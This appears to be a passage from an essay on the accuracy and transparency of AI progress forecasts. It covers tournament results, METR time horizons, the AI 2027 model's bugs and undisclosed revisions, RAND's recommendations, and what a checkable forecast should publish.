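| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Language models improved faster than either group expected, and this affected all four questions, so the outcomes are not independent. If they were, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1.

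The experts may also have done better partly because they were optimistic about their own fields. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

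Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that it was better than extending the trend.

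The tournament also tested whether short-range accuracy could identify whose long-run forecasts to trust. It could not, because the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

### An expert panel overtaken during its own survey

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11. In one question, respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

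On May 8, while people were still answering, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Horizons had already passed the public's median and covered about 84% of the rise that experts expected by December. The question is still open, but GPT-6 Astra has probably passed the other two medians as well. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, and if the same ratio holds for Astra, its 80% horizon would be about four hours.

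The experts' median forecast implies a doubling time of 7.1 months, almost exactly METR's long-run figure. Extending the recent trend, with a doubling time of about 4.5 months, would have given 5.5 hours. The median therefore looks like an extension of the older, slower trend, although METR had published the faster one in January.

The experts' longer forecast looks even more cautious. The median expert gave a 50% chance that some model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Eight hours is only 1.4 doublings above Mythos Preview's level. Horizons would reach it in mid-2030 if they doubled about once every three years, and in early 2027 if they grew at the long-run pace. Superforecasters expected it in 2028, and the public in 2037.

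### How large the misses were, and in which direction

Very few of these forecasts came with a range that can be checked against the outcome. Cotra's central 60% range just about contained the outcome, and so did the 80% range for the doubling time in *AI 2027*. The speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November fell outside the 80% intervals of the AI Futures Project's August distributions. The superforecasters gave three of the four AI outcomes in the tournament a probability below 10%, so those outcomes would probably have fallen outside their 80% intervals. These cases are too few and too different to give a useful coverage rate. The published comparisons for the surveys mostly use medians, which can't show whether a forecaster's range was wide enough.

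The forecasts that missed more often underestimated progress than overestimated it, but not in every period. The tournament's participants underestimated AI progress from 2022 to 2025. In 2025, however, the *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, SWE-bench scores were lower than the survey's forecasters expected, and the jump that Greenblatt had considered possible did not happen. In 2026, Cotra, the expert panel and the AI Futures Project all underestimated progress. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in its first-quarter update, in April, that AI coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous few months.

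The errors cluster by year, so the questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are closely correlated with scores on the survey's other three benchmarks. If, for illustration, the errors on all five had a correlation of 0.6, they would provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent questions.

The survey's forecasters predicted benchmarks better than effects on the world. The forecast change was between 0.6 and 1.8 times the actual change for the five benchmarks, compared with 0.4 times for revenue and 6.6 times for public concern. Epoch AI suggests that this is because forecasters had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate. However, only two questions covered such effects, and the forecasts were too low for revenue and too high for public concern. Benchmark scores also have a maximum,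 which limits how wrong a forecast can be. Over three years, the tournament's superforecasters did badly on benchmarks too, so the survey's good benchmark results for 2025 may depend on the short period or on who took part.

This difference matters because transformative AI is defined by its effects on society. Someone who could forecast time horizons perfectly would still not know how much work companies will hand over to AI or how quickly the economy will change. The error in the revenue forecast is a reason not to assume that these effects will lag behind benchmark scores, although revenue measures what customers pay, not how much AI changes their work.

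### From one year to several

Cotra's median and the survey's revenue forecast were each wrong by 0.7 to 0.9 doublings after about a year. The illustration of Farmer and Lafond's formula has a similar one-year error, which roughly triples by the sixth year. A forecaster who was off by less than a doubling this year should therefore still give a wide range for a milestone several years away.

A milestone ten doublings away would take almost six years to reach at the expert panel's implied doubling time of 7.1 months, and three years at the 3.6 months that Faisal reported in November.

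One-year tests also leave out the part of a model that often matters most for forecasting a distant date. When the AI Futures Project replaced its model in December 2025, its median for full coding automation moved by roughly three to five years. *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the main cause as a better treatment of how AI automates AI research. A year of time-horizon data could not have justified so large a change, and the survey and panel questions about benchmark scores could not have tested it.

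The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

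## What forecasters publish and what a reader can check

Readers need different amounts of detail from a published forecast of transformative AI, depending on how they use it. A planner who looks up the chance that a milestone arrives before some deadline needs only the milestone, its condition and the final distribution. A critic who replaces an assumption and recalculates the date needs nearly everything that went into the forecast, as does a scorer who later compares it with what happened.

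### What a checkable forecast contains

| What to publish | What a reader can't detect if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Milestone and condition | The forecaster may decide afterwards what counts as arrival, or blame a miss on a slowdown that the forecast should have allowed for. |
| Each member's distribution | One badly wrong model may be moving the combined date. |
| Weights | The forecaster may have chosen weights that give a date they already believed in. |
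| Pooling rule | The range may be narrow only because the rule ignores disagreement between the members. |
| Data and residuals | The curve may have missed past AI models in a consistent direction. |
| What the intervals include | An input with a single fixed value may have made the range too narrow. |
| Manual adjustments | The final date may owe more to the forecaster's opinion than to the models. |
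| Code | The program may not calculate what the text describes. |
| Dated versions | The forecaster may have quietly replaced a forecast that was going wrong. |

The nine-month bug in the *AI 2027* forecast shows why readers need both the code and a comparison with the past. Lifland estimated that AI multiplied the speed of research by about 1.1 in early 2025, and that a Superhuman Coder would multiply it by 8.5. For the halfway point between them, the code used the geometric mean, √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. As a result, the code made AI speed up research too early.

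The computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code and ran the model backwards. For earlier years it gave values below 1, which would mean AI had been slowing research down. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the group had not run this test before publication and would have found the bug if it had.

Fixing the bug also changed which curve fitted past time horizons. Before the fix, the exponential curve matched them fairly well and the superexponential curve matched them poorly. Afterwards, the superexponential curve fitted much better, and the exponential curve missed the three earliest models by more than before. The group attributes much of the new fit to luck. A reader who had seen only the original residuals would have counted them as evidence against superexponential growth, although a bug elsewhere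 in the program had produced them.

### What five forecasting projects publish

| Publication | Milestone and condition | Weights and pooling | Ranges | Comparison with past data | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* forecast page | Defined; excludes catastrophes and deliberate slowdowns | Numbers for the growth curves, only words for the two models | 80% ranges for each model and forecaster | No residuals | Change log for May 2025 |
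| AI Futures Model site and updates | Defined; condition explicit since August 2026 | Weighted mixture of three methods | 10%, 50% and 90% dates for each forecaster | Simulations start in 2012, so readers can compare them with the past | Dated updates |
| Epoch AI's timeline review | Differs between members | Weights from each staff member; both pooling rules named | 10%, 50% and 90% dates for each member | No residuals | Note about one revision |
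| METR's time-horizon releases | Measure a capability, not the arrival of a milestone | One curve, so no weights | 95% intervals for horizons and doubling times | Readers can calculate residuals from the horizons and release dates | Numbered task sets |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Dated questions with measurable answers | Median answer | Spread of answers between experts | Possible when questions resolve | Dated surveys |

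Epoch AI and the *AI 2027* page publish weights but no residuals, so a reader can change the mixture but can't see how well each model fitted past data. METR publishes intervals but no weights, so its interval for a future date doesn't account for the possibility that a different curve is right. The expert panel's median counts every respondent equally but doesn't show how much each relied on any particular growth model.

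Epoch AI also changed its review after publication, when the forecasting team Samotsvety revised its dates. Epoch AI notes in the review that the new dates are significantly earlier than the original ones, but the table lists only the new dates. A reader who wants to score the original forecast has to find it elsewhere.

The *AI 2027* page shows how much judgment went into the final dates. In April 2025 Lifland's two models had medians in 2027 and 2028, and both of Jurkovic's had medians in 2027. But the final medians were 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic, later than either model's, so no choice of weights could have produced them. Lifland and Jurkovic mention geopolitics and macroeconomics among the outside factors they considered, but don't say how many months each factor added.

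The page is more informative about disagreements within the model that starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks. It lists seven gaps between doing well on the benchmark and being a Superhuman Coder, and each forecaster estimated how long AI would need to cross each gap at the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland's median estimates add up to about 43 months and those from the company FutureSearch to about 75, though adding medians gives only a rough total. The largest difference, about 12 months, is over how long AI will need to learn to work without tests or other outside feedback. FutureSearch expected AI to reach the required time horizon sooner than Lifland did. Evidence about vague, hard-to-check projects would therefore help a reader choose between these forecasts more than another point on METR's trend line, which would not settle the disagreement.

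One of the seven gaps is an allowance for unknown difficulties, which Lifland set at 5.5 months and FutureSearch at 14.7. Such allowances are easy to miss because the program treats them like any other input. The page also showed a curve fitted to past benchmark scores, but the simulation used each forecaster's own range of dates, which only partly followed that curve. This judgment was even harder to see, and the group added a sentence to explain it after titotal's critique.

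### An update without an announcement

On May 7, 2025, five weeks after publishing the forecast behind a widely read scenario, Lifland revised both models, making their median dates more than a year later. He did not announce the change, so people who had read the page in April had no reason to check it again. titotal noticed the new version while writing the critique, which appeared in June. Lifland apologised for updating the forecast quietly and promised an announcement. Kokotajlo had not yet reviewed the new version in depth, so it was unclear whose forecast it was.

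Lifland documented the changes well, however, listing seven with the effect of each on the median and linking to the revised code. The listed effects on the time-horizon model add up to 21 months, while its median moved by 18. For the other model, five changes moved the median later by a total of 17 months and two moved it earlier by 4, a net shift of 13 months, while the model's median moved by 15. Lifland explained that each figure came from 5,000 random simulations and could be off by a month or two. Few forecasters give readers this much to check, though a change log helps only readers who know the forecast has changed.

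The AI Futures Project has since published its revisions as separate, dated posts. In April 2026 it announced that Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and explained why.

### The graph that did not come from the model

The group's most visible chart, which appeared on the *AI 2027* website and in social media posts, showed METR's measurements and a curve rising steeply to a Superhuman Coder in March 2027. Lifland drew the curve from a simple rule, in which each doubling of the time horizon took 15% less time than the one before. Readers could easily mistake it for the output of the more complex forecasting model, whose superexponential runs used a 10% reduction and separately calculated how much AI would speed up research.

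titotal called it a "false graph". The group conceded that it should have used a path from the model or said clearly that the curve was something else. Lifland had planned to replace the curve but ran out of time before publication.

Well after the critique, the group found that the curve didn't follow the simpler rule either. A bug had applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the horizon instead of doublings of the horizon. The published curve rose much faster in 2025 than the model's curves usually did, and was at the edge of the range even among simulations that reached a Superhuman Coder in March 2027.

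To draw a representative path, the group now starts with the simulations that reach the milestone in the median month. It calculates their median horizon for each month, then picks the simulation closest to those medians. The revised chart on the website shows the original curve alongside paths from the model.

The mistake mattered because people used the chart to judge new evidence. In April 2025 Scott Alexander wrote that OpenAI's latest models had landed on "the faster curve we predicted". The AI Futures Project argues in its response that the chart understated the group's case, because the same results would have been further above the model's typical path. That is true of those results, but the model had not produced the curve, so a match with it could not support the model. Later in 2025, readers who relied on the same curve judged the forecast too harshly. The group accepts that the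 early results were only minor evidence, and that they were more informative about the speed of growth than about whether it was accelerating.

### The clarification of January 2026

In January 2026 the group published a post explaining how its forecasts had changed, because several newspapers had mixed up its old and new statistics. Feedback suggested that other readers were confused too. The post gives the most likely year, the median, and the result of a single run with every input at its median. It also separates the models' output from the forecasters' final views. To prevent further mix-ups, the group changed the default inputs on the model's website from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's.

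The post includes a history of both forecasters' medians, which they had to reconstruct from old statements. When a statement gave only a year, the AI Futures Project plotted the middle of that year. Lifland's median moved from 2050 to 2038 between July 2022 and January 2024. He could no longer remember exactly why, but thought it was probably because progress had been faster than expected. Without a record of his reasons, no one can tell whether that revision was a good response to the evidence.

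### RAND on the gaps in forecasting

Even full disclosure helps little if nobody checks the work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that single teams or individuals typically build the influential models. Unlike in climate science, outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. The review also points to a lack of resolved forecasts and to benchmarks that AI models soon max out or that developers train for.

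The *AI 2027* forecast is a partial exception. The group behind it offered bounties for criticism and paid two outside critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. Their corrections, along with a few smaller fixes by the group itself, moved the time-horizon model's median by 27 months. The group also mentions an apparent error in an influential model by Tom Davidson. Correcting it would move that model's median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. These cases support RAND's recommendation that funders pay for independent replication, because volunteers found large errors with very little money. RAND also wants rival models with different structures and a public comparison of their assumptions.

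RAND advises decision-makers to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, rather than plan around one date. It considers the general shift towards earlier dates a robust signal and any specific date a weak one. It may be too confident in the general shift, because although it emphasises that surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved in the same direction, it also warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors similar.

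Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what evidence would trigger a reassessment. One example is AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks. By November 2026 the best models' reported time horizon on METR's measure was about a working week. One more doubling could bring it to two weeks, although real projects are messier than METR's tasks. RAND doesn't want triggers to set off automatic responses, partly because AI has already passed several remarkable thresholds without much change in policy.

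RAND wants security measures to depend on what AI can do in tests before its release, and help for workers to depend on changes in employment and wages. But it warns that governments have to build these worker programmes years before they need them.

RAND says the difference between 2027 and 2030 has "limited operational consequence". That is reasonable for a government deciding whether to hire people who can evaluate AI systems, since it should hire them either way, but less so for a research funder choosing between a one-year project and a three-year one. Both would get more help from the conditional forecasts RAND calls for than from a single distribution. Conditional forecasts would show how the dates change under different policies, whereas the AI Futures Project's main forecasts cover only the case without a deliberate slowdown.

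### Objections to publishing all of this

One objection is that exact weights make guesses look like measurements. titotal argued that the charts and code of *AI 2027* could persuade a casual reader that the forecast was a rigorous extrapolation. titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast because yearly forecasts would "only cement overconfidence". On this view, people should choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

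Lifland replied that people can't avoid making decisions that depend on a timeline. Someone deciding whether to go to law school might accept a 10% chance that general AI arrives before graduation, but not a 60% chance. "Extreme uncertainty" is too vague to guide that decision. If it means, for example, that arrival is equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance of arrival within a decade is 1%, far below what many people at AI companies would say.

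This is a good defence of using numbers, but it doesn't justify trusting a weight to two decimal places. The group has since added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Epoch AI went further and published each staff member's weights, so readers could see how much the combined forecast depends on whose judgment they use.

Openness also doesn't make a complicated model easy to check. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and Thomas Kwa's alternative has eight. Testing how every pair of parameters interacts would mean examining 528 pairs in the first model and 28 in the second. Kwa, who had written a summary of the larger model, still found it very complex.

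But the simpler model covers less. Kwa notes in the METR (2026) write-up that it doesn't separate research judgment from software engineering, so he uses it to forecast when AI will automate research, not how fast AI will improve afterwards. The AI Futures Project argues that if its model left out an important factor, it would have to adjust for that factor by intuition, which would be harder for readers to examine. This argument is persuasive for factors that change the forecast date a lot. For the rest, a forecaster could publish a small model next to the large one and explain any difference between their dates. A reader could then check the small model in full and concentrate on the parts of the large one that change the date.

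The last objection is that most people will quote the median whatever else a forecaster publishes. The press coverage of January 2026 suggests that they will quote a single date, though not always the median. Forecasters can prepare by putting their names, the milestone, the condition and the date of the forecast next to the number, and by leading with the same statistic every time. The full distribution is still worth publishing for the few people who will use it, since corrections from just two readers, titotal and Johnson, changed the forecast.
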